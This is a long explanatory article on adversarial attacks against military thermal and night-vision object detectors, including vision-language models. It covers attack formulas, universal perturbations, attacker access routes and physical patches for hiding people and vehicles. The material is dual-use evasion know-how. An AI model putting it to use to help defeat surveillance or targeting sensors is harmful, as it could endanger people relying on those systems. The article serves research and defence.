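# Adversarial machine learning in military night vision and sensing

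## How do machines see at night, and what is an adversarial attack?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs deliberately changed to make a trained model give a wrong answer, and of ways to make models withstand them. Its best-known demonstrations use daylight photographs, but armies also run machine learning on thermal and low-light imagery to find people and vehicles that a tired operator could overlook. Small changes to a scene, a camera's signal or a set of training images can make the software miss a tank or mark one where there is none. Much military work on the problem is unpublished. The public research comes mostly from universities, security researchers who study self-driving car cameras, and a handful of defence laboratories.

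### Intensifiers, near-infrared cameras and thermal cameras

An image intensifier is the tube inside traditional night-vision goggles. Faint light knocks electrons loose from a coated surface, the tube multiplies them, and they strike a phosphor screen, which glows with a brighter copy of the scene. The tube detects reflected moonlight, starlight or the glow of a distant town, both in visible light and in the near infrared, the band just beyond red. In a traditional goggle the picture goes straight to the eye, so there is no software to attack. Newer instruments put a digital sensor behind the intensifier, so a neural network can process the output.

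A near-infrared camera records the same kind of reflected light with a digital sensor and no intensifier tube. On a dark night it may not collect enough light for a clean picture, so many of these cameras carry a near-infrared lamp, as home security cameras do. The lamp gives a steady image in complete darkness, and people nearby can't see its light with the naked eye. The drawback for a soldier is that anyone else with a goggle or a near-infrared camera can see the lamp.

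Thermal cameras need no light because they record the radiation that objects give off when warm, mostly in two bands: the mid-wave infrared (MWIR, about 3–5 micrometres) and the long-wave infrared (LWIR, about 8–14 micrometres). Cameras use these bands partly because the atmosphere absorbs almost all radiation between 5 and 7.5 micrometres, according to the review *Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement and Non-Destructive Testing* (Usamentiaga, Venegas and colleagues, 2014). The choice also depends on the temperature of the objects. An object radiates most strongly at a wavelength, in metres, of 0.0029 divided by its temperature in kelvin. A person or a parked car at around 300 K peaks near 9.7 micrometres, in the long-wave band, while an exhaust pipe at 700 K peaks near 4.1 micrometres, in the mid-wave band.

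The same scene can look very different to these instruments. *The TRICLOBS Dynamic Multi-Band Image Data Set* (Toet, Hogervorst and Pinkus, 2016), from the Dutch research organisation TNO and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a system that aligned two digital image intensifiers (one for visible light, one for near infrared) with a long-wave thermal camera and filmed people and vehicles through all three at once. After long rain or early in the morning, soil, plants and buildings have cooled to similar temperatures, so the background loses detail in the thermal image but stays sharp in the visible one. People and vehicles tend to be clearer in the thermal image, where their heat can make them stand out even when they match the background's colour and brightness and disappear in the visible image.

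An attack has to change the quantity that the sensor measures. A pattern in black and white ink shows up clearly through an intensifier, but it may be barely visible in a thermal image if both inks are equally warm and radiate equally well.

### Emissivity and apparent temperature

A thermal image looks like a map of temperature, but the camera measures radiation, and two surfaces at the same temperature can radiate quite different amounts. Emissivity is the number that describes this: how strongly a surface radiates heat compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1. Living tissue comes to about 0.9 or higher, according to Harrap, Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues (2018), in *Reporting of thermography parameters in biology*. An opaque surface that emits poorly makes up for it by reflecting well, so the camera also receives heat from the surroundings that has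 bounced off the object. With e for emissivity, and leaving out the air in between, the total is

W = e · σ · T_obj⁴ + (1 − e) · σ · T_ref⁴

where T_obj is the temperature of the object, T_ref that of the surroundings it reflects, and σ a constant of nature (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power). The full equation that Harrap and colleagues give adds the air's absorption and its own faint glow. At close range both hardly count. Over a long distance, or in very hot or humid air, they do.

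Apparent temperature is what a viewer would read off the image by treating every surface as a perfect emitter:

T_app = [e · T_obj⁴ + (1 − e) · T_ref⁴]^(1/4)

A surface at 300 K (27 °C) in surroundings at 280 K (7 °C) appears to be at about 299.1 K if its emissivity is 0.95. With an emissivity of 0.5, the same surface at the same temperature appears to be at about 290.5 K, which removes nearly half of its contrast with the background. The calculation covers all wavelengths, but a real camera detects only one band, so the figures would differ somewhat.

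Side by side, the two surfaces would appear to differ by about 8.6 K in the image. According to Usamentiaga and colleagues, the smallest difference that typical infrared cameras can register is 0.02 to 0.05 K, so the gap is well over a hundred times what the camera needs to show an edge. Someone who wants to alter a thermal image can therefore change a surface's temperature or its emissivity, and changing the emissivity requires no power source.

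### From the lens to a labelled box

When a long-wave camera is pointed at a truck, its lens focuses radiation from the truck onto a grid of tiny detectors. The lens is made of germanium or a similar material because ordinary glass blocks these wavelengths. Uncooled cameras use detectors called microbolometers, which change an electrical signal when the radiation warms them slightly. More sensitive cameras use detectors that a built-in refrigerator keeps cold. The grid is coarse compared with a phone camera's. The thermal camera that Toet and colleagues used had 384 × 288 elements.

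Electronics then convert each signal into a number, typically of 14 bits, which allows 16,384 levels. The elements' responses diverge as they warm and cool, so the camera recalibrates them every few minutes, a process called non-uniformity correction. A contrast step, usually some form of histogram equalisation, spreads out values that would otherwise fall within a narrow range of grey. Finally, the software reduces the result to an 8-bit image with 256 levels. An even reduction would map 64 of the original levels to each shade.

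The last stage is the detector, a neural network that takes the 8-bit image and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a score for how likely the box is to hold an object, and a label such as "truck". Labelled infrared images are scarce, so developers usually start with a network trained on colour photographs and then continue its training on thermal images. At TNO, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf did this with YOLOv3, a widely used detector, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They copied each grey frame into all of the network's three colour channels.

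So the network receives shades of grey, not temperatures. The shades depend on the truck, on whatever else is in view, and on the state of the camera's correction. An attacker can therefore interfere in several places before the image reaches any machine learning.

### What target recognition does for a crew

Target recognition software finds and labels people or vehicles in sensor imagery. Automatic target recognition (ATR) acts without a person, as in the last seconds of a missile's flight. Aided target recognition (AiTR) draws boxes or cues on a screen and leaves the judgement to the operator.

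The main argument for the aid is that people have limited attention. Van Lier and colleagues point out that searching a video stream by hand for hours is tedious and exhausting, and that the same few people may have several streams to watch and other tasks to do. Their targets may be small, distant or camouflaged. The US Army wants this kind of help for drones too. In *C5ISR Center research enables Soldiers to 'see' farther through advanced UAS optics*, a report on a compact new telescope for unmanned aircraft, Lafontaine (2026) quotes an Army engineer who expects the telescope to work with aided target recognition for "rapid search and cueing".

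Van Lier and colleagues argue that when people are watching the screen, an attack has to fool the software and also escape their notice. That holds for an attack on the picture, but it is less clear for a vehicle that the software fails to mark, since an operator with four screens and a cueing system may never look closely at the one without a cue. An automatic seeker has no operator who could notice the attack.

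### The Army's night-vision laboratory and its images

Much of the public research on military infrared detectors leads back to one laboratory, the US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. Research papers still use the name, but the Army has dropped it. By January 2022 the head of its parent organisation, the C5ISR Center, was speaking of the "former" directorate's labs, as Mozeyko (2022), in *Former Army Vice Chief of Staff learns about game-changing technologies*, reported. (The initials stand for command, control, communications, computers, cyber, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.)

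The Center had already merged its work into two directorates. Newman (2021), in *C5ISR Center director addresses industry members, seeks partners in modernization*, names Donald Reago as head of the Research and Technology Integration directorate. According to the Potomac Officers Club biography *Don Reago*, he ran the Night Vision directorate until October 2020, and the new directorate has a staff of about 800 and a remit that includes electro-optics, image processing and aviation sensors. It is evidently the Night Vision directorate's successor, though its remit is broader. Lafontaine (2026), in *Army C5ISR Center, industry collaborate to advance night-vision technology*, uses a more recent name, the Research and Technology Directorate, and describes night-vision work that continues at Fort Belvoir. The Center is part of the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command.

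The old directorate's most useful contribution to outsiders is the ATR Algorithm Development Image Database. SENSIAC, the military sensing information centre that first sold it, announced its unlimited public release from 1 August 2008. DSIAC, the defence information centre that now distributes it, lists 185 gigabytes of visible and mid-wave infrared imagery of people, foreign military vehicles and civilian vehicles, with weather records, the true position of each target, and the calculated temperature difference between target and background.

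Van Lier and colleagues list nine vehicles in the recordings: seven Soviet-designed military vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, plus a pickup truck and a sport utility vehicle. Each drives around a circle 100 metres across at about 16 kilometres an hour. Cameras film them from 1,000 to 5,000 metres away in steps of 500 metres, in mid-wave infrared by day and night and in visible light by day only. Each video lasts about a minute, at 30 frames a second. Arif and Mahalanobis (2020), in *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-Wave Infrared Images Using Deep Learning*, count ten kinds of vehicle, perhaps because they count separately the howitzer that one of the vehicles tows. They also stress how small and distorted the targets look, with background and clutter filling most of the frame. Through the same lens, a vehicle at 5,000 metres covers one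 twenty-fifth of the image area that it covers at 1,000.

The collection is large but narrow. A few vehicles repeat one manoeuvre, and neighbouring frames are so alike that the TNO team used only every fifteenth to train its detector. It contains no long-wave imagery. But it shows real military vehicles at realistic distances, with labels, and anyone can compare results on it, a combination that is rare in public data.

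### What makes an image adversarial

Write x for an image, as a list of pixel values, and O(x) for the set of boxes and labels that a detector returns. An adversarial example is an altered image x′ that stays close to x and makes O(x′) wrong. "Close" needs a definition, and the usual one limits the largest change to any single pixel:

x′ = x + n, where |nᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here n is the perturbation, and ε limits its L∞ norm, the largest change to any pixel. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a limit of 8/255 means that no pixel in an 8-bit image may change by more than eight grey levels. What counts as a wrong output depends on the attacker's aim. The detector may report objects that do not exist, misplace a box or mistake a tank for a truck. In a vanishing attack, the kind that van Lier and colleagues study, the attacker wants the detector to report no objects, written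 O(x′) = ∅.

How does anyone find such an n? The method turns the training of the network around. During training, developers measure the network's error with a loss L, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct answer y, and adjust the network's internal weights to bring it down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes how L would change with each pixel of the image. That list of sensitivities is the gradient, ∇ₓL. The fast gradient sign method then shifts every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the error:

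x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, +1 or −1, and drops its magnitude. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of nᵢgᵢ over all pixels, where nᵢ is the change to pixel i and gᵢ is the gradient there. If no nᵢ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when each nᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ, and it then equals ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. Each pixel contributes very little, but the TNO detector takes images of 800 × 800 pixels, and 640,000 tiny contributions that all raise the loss can add up to a large error. Random noise of the same strength raises the loss at some pixels and lowers it at others, so its effects mostly cancel out. This is why a detector can work on a grainy picture and still fail on a carefully altered one that looks cleaner.

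One step is quick but crude, because the approximation holds only near the starting image. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. The version that van Lier and colleagues use is

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π[x′ₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(x′ₜ, ∅))]

where t counts the steps, α is the step size, and Π trims the result so that no pixel strays more than ε from the original. The minus sign is deliberate. The one-step formula raises the error measured against the true answer. This one lowers the error measured against a false answer, "there is nothing here", until the network agrees.

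An attacker can also run the procedure over many training frames and keep a single n that works on all of them. Researchers call this a universal perturbation. With it, the attacker doesn't have to compute a new pattern for every frame of live video, which would be difficult for someone who has just broken into a camera.

### Where an attacker gets in, and with what knowledge

In these formulas, the attacker can set pixel values at will. On a military system, that requires access to the image file or video stream between the camera and the detector. Van Lier and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get this access through a tampered software update, a compromised supplier, or a few minutes with the hardware during maintenance. They think the probability is generally low, given the encryption and access controls around such systems, but justify the study by how severe the consequences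 would be. An attacker that deep inside a vehicle's electronics might have simpler options than a subtle pattern, but the pattern has the advantage of going unnoticed.

An attacker can target the scene without breaking into the system, by changing the object or its surroundings. One method is an adversarial patch, a pattern confined to a limited area and optimised to make a detector fail. The pattern must work despite changes in distance, viewing angle and weather, and after the camera has processed the image. For a thermal camera, it must also consist of differences in heat or emissivity. The limit ε matters little here, because a patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, provided that it stays small or looks harmless.

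A third kind of attack targets the sensor. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues studied thermal cameras for self-driving cars and used heat sources to disrupt the correction and contrast stages, so the image was already wrong when it reached the detector. They also cite another group's work that used electromagnetic interference to corrupt the data leaving a thermal sensor. Neither approach requires an optimised pattern. There is some overlap with scene attacks, since a heat source is also part of the scene, but the weakness is in the camera and would remain even with a better neural network.

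All of these are evasion attacks, which mislead a trained model while it is in use. Poisoning attacks happen earlier, when the attacker slips corrupted examples into the training data and the model learns the errors in them.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has its architecture, weights and gradients, and can apply the formulas above directly. Van Lier and colleagues write that an attacker could obtain these through an insider at a partner organisation, theft over a network or the dismantling of captured equipment. Developers who build on a public model also make some of this information available to attackers. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals, but may send it images and study its answers, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it wasn't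 designed for. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

These labels describe only the attacker's knowledge of the model. Bhupathiraju and colleagues call their attacks black-box, and the attacks need no access to the detector or the victim's camera. But they assume that the attacker has used manuals, data sheets or tests on a similar unit to learn the camera's contrast settings and how often it recalibrates. This is a modest assumption for a mass-market camera but may be a demanding one for a military sight.

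### How researchers score an attack

Two numbers recur in this literature, and neither is as simple as it looks.

Mean average precision (mAP) scores a detector from 0 to 1. To calculate it, researchers first decide which predicted boxes count as correct. They divide the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area that the two cover, and commonly require a result of at least 50%, as the TNO team does. A box of the right size that is too far to one side by a third of its width exactly meets that threshold. This allows an error of ten pixels for a vehicle 30 pixels wide, but only two pixels for one 6 pixels wide. Detectors therefore lose points on distant targets for tiny position errors that would not trouble an operator.

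Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If a detector draws 80 boxes around 100 vehicles and 72 are right, its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 0.72. Lowering the confidence at which it reports an object generally raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class of object as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes. mAP falls when the detector misses a tank, when it invents one and when it calls a tank a truck. A crew would care a great deal which of these errors had occurred, but could not tell from the score alone. A reported "50% drop" from 0.8 is also ambiguous, because it could mean half of the score, leaving 0.4, or 50 percentage points, leaving 0.3.

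Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack causes the intended error, but studies define a trial differently. Suppose a detector misses a vehicle in 20 of 100 frames with no attack, and under attack misses it in those 20 and in 40 more. The success rate is 60% if all frames are counted, but 50% if only the 80 frames in which the detector found the vehicle without the attack are counted. Other studies count whole videos, people, or passes of a car. The unit matters most for video. If an attack hides a vehicle in 90% of frames, a detector running at 30 frames a second still finds it about three times a second, which could be enough for a system that needs only occasional detections to track a target.

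## How little must an infrared image change before a detector misses a vehicle?

In the most detailed public test on military vehicles, changing each pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range made a detector miss almost everything. The attacker had the advantage of a complete copy of the neural network and control of the video it received. Such attacks alter the digital image after the camera has recorded it, so the attacker never has to touch the vehicle.

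Researchers first attacked classifiers, which name the target in an image. In *Design of adversarial targets* (2019), Osahor and Nasrabadi changed a target classifier's labels by adding small perturbations to infrared images. They made both untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success, and targeted ones, which aim for a particular label, such as "truck" for a tank. They later attacked a detector that marks each pixel as target or background, altering only the target's region. An expert could still recognise the targets in the altered images, but the network could not detect them.

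### One pattern for every frame

In 2024, van Lier and colleagues at TNO attempted the harder task of making a single faint pattern that would hide vehicles in every frame, including vehicles of types and at distances not used to make it. They used the US Army's public recordings and an attack method that *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) had tested on ordinary photographs.

The method exploits how YOLOv3 produces its boxes. The network first proposes many candidate boxes across the frame. Each has a position and size, a probability for every class, and an "objectness" score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain any object. The software then discards low-confidence candidates and near-duplicates, and the operator sees the rest.

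During normal training, the loss adds up the errors in position, class and objectness. The attacker replaces the correct answer with an empty list. With no true objects to compare against, the terms for position and class drop out, and the loss shrinks to

L(x′, ∅) = −λ · Σ log(1 − Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the objectness of candidate i, the sum runs over all candidates, and λ is a constant from the network's training. Leaving λ aside, a candidate with an objectness of 0.99 adds about 4.6 to the loss, and one with 0.01 adds about 0.01. The quickest way to lower the total is to push down the most confident candidates, wherever they are in the frame and whatever they contain. Nothing in the formula refers to tanks or trucks, which helps to explain why the pattern later worked on vehicles that it had never been near.

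To make the pattern, the team froze the weights of a YOLOv3 network that it had already adapted to the infrared recordings. It started with random values within the permitted limit, added them to a training frame, and adjusted them with one small gradient step to lower the loss. It repeated this step with the same pattern on each following frame, and went through the training frames 24 times. The team also randomly flipped, shifted, zoomed and brightened the frames so that the pattern would not depend on a vehicle's exact place or size.

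All this work happens in advance, which matters for live video. Chow and colleagues needed 0.37 seconds to tailor an attack to one image, but only 0.00136 seconds to add a finished pattern. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 0.033 seconds, so tailoring an attack to each one would take about eleven times too long. But the finished pattern is weaker. On a YOLOv3 detector for everyday photographs, Chow and colleagues cut mean average precision from 0.83 to 0.003 with tailored attacks and to 0.14 with a single finished pattern.

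### How faint can the pattern be?

Van Lier and colleagues tried limits from 4 to 11 grey levels out of 255 on daytime mid-wave infrared images. Some of their average results:

| Largest change to a pixel | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 4/255 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 5/255 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 6/255 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 7/255 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
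| 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 11/255 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a limit of 4/255, mAP falls by a third, but precision and recall are no worse than without the pattern. An operator using the detector at that setting would probably notice no difference. With a limit of 8/255, the detector finds about one vehicle in 25, and most of the few boxes it draws are wrong.

The results between these two limits are erratic. Recall is lower at 5/255 than at 6/255 or 7/255, although a larger allowed change should help the attacker. Each row probably comes from a single pattern, so luck in the optimisation could explain this. An exact threshold read from the table would be unreliable.

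The team chose 8/255, or 3.1% of the range, because the pattern became easier to see from 9/255 upwards. They judged this by inspecting the images themselves, without testing operators, and they concede that a trained operator might spot the pattern.

### Other distances, other vehicles

In the first main experiment, the team made a pattern using only images of vehicles at 1,500 metres and tested it at seven other distances, from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. Through the same lens, a vehicle at 4,500 metres looks a third as wide as one at 1,500. The mean mAP over the seven distances fell from 0.55 to 0.07.

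The smallest reduction in mAP was 78%, from 0.69 to 0.15, at 2,500 metres. The largest was 100%, at 4,500 metres, but the detector scored only 0.10 there before the attack. The result at 1,000 metres is more informative because the detector scored 0.86 without the pattern and 0.09 with it.

In their abstract, van Lier and colleagues report a median reduction of more than 95% for this experiment, but the seven values in their table have a median of 90% and a mean of 89%. The attack still worked at every distance.

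For the second experiment, they made a pattern from images of two vehicles, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the sport utility vehicle, and tested it on the other seven. They did this for both infrared at night and visible light by day, with a separate detector and pattern for each.

| Images | Mean mAP without pattern | Mean mAP with pattern | Mean reduction | Least affected vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
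| Mid-wave infrared, day | 0.62 | 0.02 | 97% | BTR-70 (0.76 to 0.05) |
| Mid-wave infrared, night | 0.63 | 0.08 | 87% | ZSU-23-4 (0.74 to 0.16) |
| Visible light, day | 0.70 | 0.19 | 75% | BTR-70 (0.92 to 0.41) |

The abstract's "more than 95%" is right for daytime infrared, where the median reduction is 97%. The T-72 tank's mAP fell from 0.79 to zero. The attack was clearly weaker in visible light. The BTR-70, an eight-wheeled armoured personnel carrier, kept an mAP of 0.41there, and a crew watching video would probably still have received some cues to its presence.

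The "unseen" distances and vehicles in these experiments were new to the pattern but not to the detector, which had learned from frames of the same recordings. The terrain and cameras were also the same. The recordings contain no rain or haze, and the team does not guarantee that the pattern would work in those conditions.

### Is it the pattern or just the noise?

Any disturbance might harm a detector looking for vehicles a few pixels wide. Van Lier and colleagues therefore ran two controls on the daytime infrared images. Adding random noise with the same limit of 8/255 left mAP unchanged at 0.55. Shuffling the values of the optimised pattern into random positions lowered mAP to 0.46, a reduction of 16%.

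The shuffled version contains the same values as the real pattern, so the arrangement must account for most of the damage. But 16% is more than the random noise achieved, possibly because the shuffled pattern was stronger. Evenly distributed noise has many values near zero, and its typical size is only about 4.6 grey levels when the limit is 8. An optimisation that always steps in the direction of the gradient's sign tends to push many values to the limit.

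### Newer detectors and even smaller changes

YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and an mAP of 0.55 is unimpressive. Van Lier and colleagues say they do not know how well such a pattern would work on better detectors. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) is a study of defences, but it partly answers this question because it also reports results for undefended detectors. Its test images show streets with people, cars, buses and trucks, and the limit is again 8/255.

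Under ten-step attacks tailored to each image, YOLO-v8 fell from an mAP of 0.82 to about 0.12, and DINO, a transformer-based detector, fell from 0.87 to between 0.15 and 0.20. EFLNet, which was designed for infrared detection, had the highest score of the three without an attack, 0.88, but fell the furthest, to at most 0.09. Higher accuracy therefore gave these detectors no protection. Strong random noise was less harmful, lowering YOLO-v8 to 0.52. Whether one fixed pattern would harm a modern detector as much as these tailored attacks did remains an open question.

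South Korea's Agency for Defense Development tried much smaller changes. In *Adversarial Attacks for Deep Learning-Based Infrared Object Detection*, Kim, Hyun and colleagues (2021) borrowed ten methods from image classification, where the network classifies only one object, so that they would not have to redesign the attacks for each type of detector. In each image they picked one labelled object, raised the network's classification error on it, and ignored the rest. Choosing the largest object worked better than choosing one at random or the one nearest the centre.

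They tested the idea on EfficientDet, a detector from 2020, with 1,366 thermal street images from the camera maker FLIR. Their main score is stricter than TNO's because it averages results over ten minimum overlaps between predicted and true boxes, from 50% to 95%. The fast gradient sign method, limited to changing each pixel by 0.004, lowered this score from 0.358 to 0.294. On a scale from 0 to 1, that limit is about one grey level in an 8-bit image, an eighth of what TNO allowed.

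The drop of 6.4 points is modest partly because the test images contain between eight and nine labelled objects on average, and the attack targeted only one object in each. With higher limits, the drop for several methods approached 20 points. Four of the attacks lowered the detector's score by an average of 4.0 points, while ordinary Gaussian noise lowered it by 0.1, although the noise changed the images about 16 times as much by the team's own measure.

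Results varied a good deal between datasets. On a second set of far-infrared images, where the limits on the changes were several times lower for some methods, one of the ten attacks reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points and the most effective of the faint ones by 5.4. The Korean results show that a detector can lose some accuracy to changes that nobody could see, but not that such changes would hide a vehicle.

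### A pattern for one camera may fail on another

An attacker rarely has the exact system to practise on, so it matters whether a pattern transfers. Van Lier and colleagues tested this by applying each of their three vehicle patterns to the other two kinds of recording. The table gives the mean reduction in mAP.

| Pattern made for | Applied to infrared, day | Applied to infrared, night | Applied to visible light |
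|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

The daytime infrared pattern lost more than half of its effect at night, even with the same band and vehicles. A 39% reduction weakens a detector, but it still finds many vehicles. The visible-light pattern was almost useless on infrared images. Its 7% reduction by day was smaller than the 16% from shuffled noise.

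The images must be part of the reason, because sunlight warms one side of a vehicle and the ground around it, while after dark the engine and running gear stand out more. But the team had trained a separate detector for each kind of recording, so the network's weights changed along with the images, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. An army that used one detector around the clock might be more exposed than the 39% figure indicates, because the detector's weights would be the same at night as when the pattern was made.

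Kim and colleagues took thermal images that they had altered to mislead EfficientDet and tested them on YOLOv4, another detector that they had trained on the same data. The attacks lost most of their effect, and two of the ten made YOLOv4 slightly more accurate. The team concluded that attackers should find out which model they face and that defenders should keep it secret.

The attacker in the TNO attack therefore needs the network's weights to make the pattern, preferably the weights in current use, since each new round of training changes them. Using the pattern requires a way into the video stream, but not into the model. Different people could carry out these two steps at different times. For example, someone could copy the model from a captured vehicle, and months later someone else could tamper with a software update.

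The pattern's colour channels are a further obstacle for an attacker. An infrared camera outputs only one channel, while YOLOv3 takes three. The team copied each grey frame into all three but let the pattern have three separate channels. If these differ, an attacker would have to add the pattern after the copying, on the computer that runs the detector. A pattern added at the camera would have to be identical in all three channels, which leaves the optimisation fewer values to adjust. Compressing the video before it reaches the detector could also weaken the pattern, because compression tends to remove fine detail.

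The pattern's fine detail could also reveal the attack. Camera optics blur an image slightly, so real footage varies little from one pixel to the next, and the pattern adds a lot of variation. Van Lier and colleagues point out that this makes losslessly compressed files larger and shows up in an analysis of the image's spatial frequencies. A careful operator might also become suspicious if a detector that normally marks people and cars all day suddenly reported nothing, and the team suggests that future attacks might hide only certain types of object. The attack would not affect systems that find targets by their movement, without a neural network.

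### Vision-language models

Some developers now apply vision-language models, which take in images and text and can answer questions about a scene, to infrared imagery. *AirflowAttack* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer for these models than TNO or the Korean team found for detectors. Its pattern imitates the uneven temperatures of turbulent warm air. The pattern combines a fixed, airflow-like field with a coarse adjustment that the researchers optimised on one version of CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions. They then added the same pattern to images for four other CLIP models and six vision-language models, without access to those models.

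In a test on 9,720 images, the pattern changed the scene label that the CLIP models chose in an average of 48.5% of cases (range 38% to 54%). Four simpler disturbances, such as stripes and hot or cold patches, changed it in 28% to 37% of cases. These figures include cases where the original label was already wrong.

The changes are larger than in the TNO study. The nominal limit is 100/255, or 39% of the brightness range. Su and colleagues stress that the average change is about 3.4 grey levels, but the pattern peaks at almost 88. When they lowered the limit to 20/255, the pattern changed 12.9% of labels in a smaller set of images, compared with 42.2% at the full limit.

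Optimisation also added only modestly to the attack's effect. On the model the team used for tuning, the fixed airflow field alone changed 38.5% of labels, and the optimised version changed about 48%. On the largest CLIP model, simulated turbulence with no optimisation changed 36.9%, against 38.3% for the full attack. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore reflect these models' sensitivity to any large, smooth disturbance.

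The same doubt applies to the most striking result, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL's higher score under attack on questions about infrared features (94.4%, up from 86.6%). Su and colleagues think the model mistook the false airflow for real heat patterns. They may be right, but all four simpler disturbances also raised its score to about 94%. The attack lowered its accuracy at naming the scene from 35% to 22%, and plain stripes lowered it to 21%.

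Another weakness is that it is unclear how many of the images came from a thermal camera. The team selected them from five public collections of captioned aerial and satellite pictures by searching file names and metadata, and describes them as "infrared-style". The work is also purely digital, and nobody has yet produced the pattern with real heat sources.

The scores for recognising objects in the picture are the most relevant to hiding a vehicle. Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 33 to 29 out of 100, and the other five models lost between 0.1 and 4.2 points. None of the six changes remained statistically significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. Su and colleagues suggest that objects remain recognisable because a faint, smooth pattern leaves their sharp local contrast in place.

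## Can a person or vehicle be hidden from a thermal detector in the real world?

Researchers have hidden people and cars from thermal detectors in real scenes, mostly at distances under ten metres and against the detector they had designed the pattern to fool. In the best-controlled tests, detectors missed 77% to 91% of the people or cars carrying an optimised pattern, and at most 27% of those carrying similar material in random shapes or places. These rates depend on the confidence threshold for reporting an object, and lowering it can remove most of the effect.

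### What a thermal pattern has to control

Adversarial patches for daylight cameras are usually colour prints. A printer can give every dot its own mix of colours, so the optimisation has thousands of values to adjust. A thermal image has only one value per pixel, and the print almost disappears in it because the inks are about equally warm and radiate about equally well. Sunlight can warm dark ink more than pale ink, but that contrast fades when a cloud blocks the sun.

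A physical attack has to change a surface's temperature or emissivity. Heated elements and cold patches change the temperature directly. Insulation keeps body heat from reaching the outer surface, which then stays closer to the temperature of the air. A low-emissivity film reduces the radiation the surface emits without changing its temperature.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used such a film on cars in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*. They put its emissivity at about 0.1, compared with about 0.8 for the body of a car. By the formula for apparent temperature, a panel at 310 K (37 °C) in surroundings at 290 K (17 °C) would appear to be about 306 K where it is bare and 292 K where the film covers it, a contrast of 14 K between two surfaces at the same temperature. The pattern vanishes if the panel cools to the temperature of its surroundings, because the formula then gives the same result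 for any emissivity.

Insulation has a similar limit. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* that in weather above about 30 °C, their insulating patches come close to body temperature and the pattern loses its contrast.

The designer also has few shades to work with because a single material shows up as roughly one shade of grey, as Wei, Yu and Huang point out in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023). That leaves only the patch's shape and position to optimise. Fine detail helps little, because heat spreads and thermal sensors have low resolution. The typical result is one or more dark shapes on a bright body.

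### Camouflage and adversarial patterns

Ordinary thermal camouflage brings a target's apparent temperature close to that of the background. This lowers contrast for any observer, human or machine, so the user doesn't need to know which detector is in use. It works well only if it covers most of the target and suits the background, which changes as the target moves.

An adversarial pattern can leave most of the target as bright as before, or even add contrast. Someone looking at the thermal image may see a person with odd dark marks, while the detector's score for that person falls below the threshold for drawing a box.

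Insulating patches evidently hide a person partly by blocking heat, but their arrangement adds more. In the clothing study, Zhu and colleagues compared arrangements in simulation, using equal numbers of patches. An optimised arrangement hid the wearer in 86% of images, a random one in 38%, and ordinary clothing in 5%. Using many more patches lowered success slightly, to 84%, and the team cites its own earlier finding that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect. That finding is little evidence about purpose-made camouflage, which has to match the background as well as block heat.

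An attack can work better when the patch contrasts with its background, although camouflage tries to remove that contrast. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study from China's National University of Defense Technology, found that black patches succeeded in 82% of simulated cases, while patches in a grey close to the background's succeeded in only 35%. The shade mattered much less in the simulations in *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), where black patches succeeded 62% of the time and lighter ones between 52% and 61%.

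None of these studies measured whether a person watching the thermal image would miss the target. Hu and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to rate how inconspicuous the patches looked in sample images, and the average rating was 3.6 out of 5. But rating a picture is a different task from searching a scene for a person. Several teams put the patches inside clothing, which hides them from the naked eye but not from a thermal camera.

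### How software designs a pattern

Write θ for the numbers that describe the pattern, such as the positions of patches or the outline of a shape. Let R(x, θ, t) be a simulated thermal image of target x with that pattern under conditions t, and let s be the detector's confidence that the target is there. The attacker looks for the θ that makes the average confidence as low as possible:

θ* = arg min_θ E[ s(R(x, θ, t)) ]

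Here E is the average over many images and conditions, including distance, viewing angle, sensor noise, temperature changes and small errors in placing the pattern. Researchers call this averaging "expectation over transformation". Without it, a pattern tuned to one picture tends to fail when the person turns or the cloth creases.

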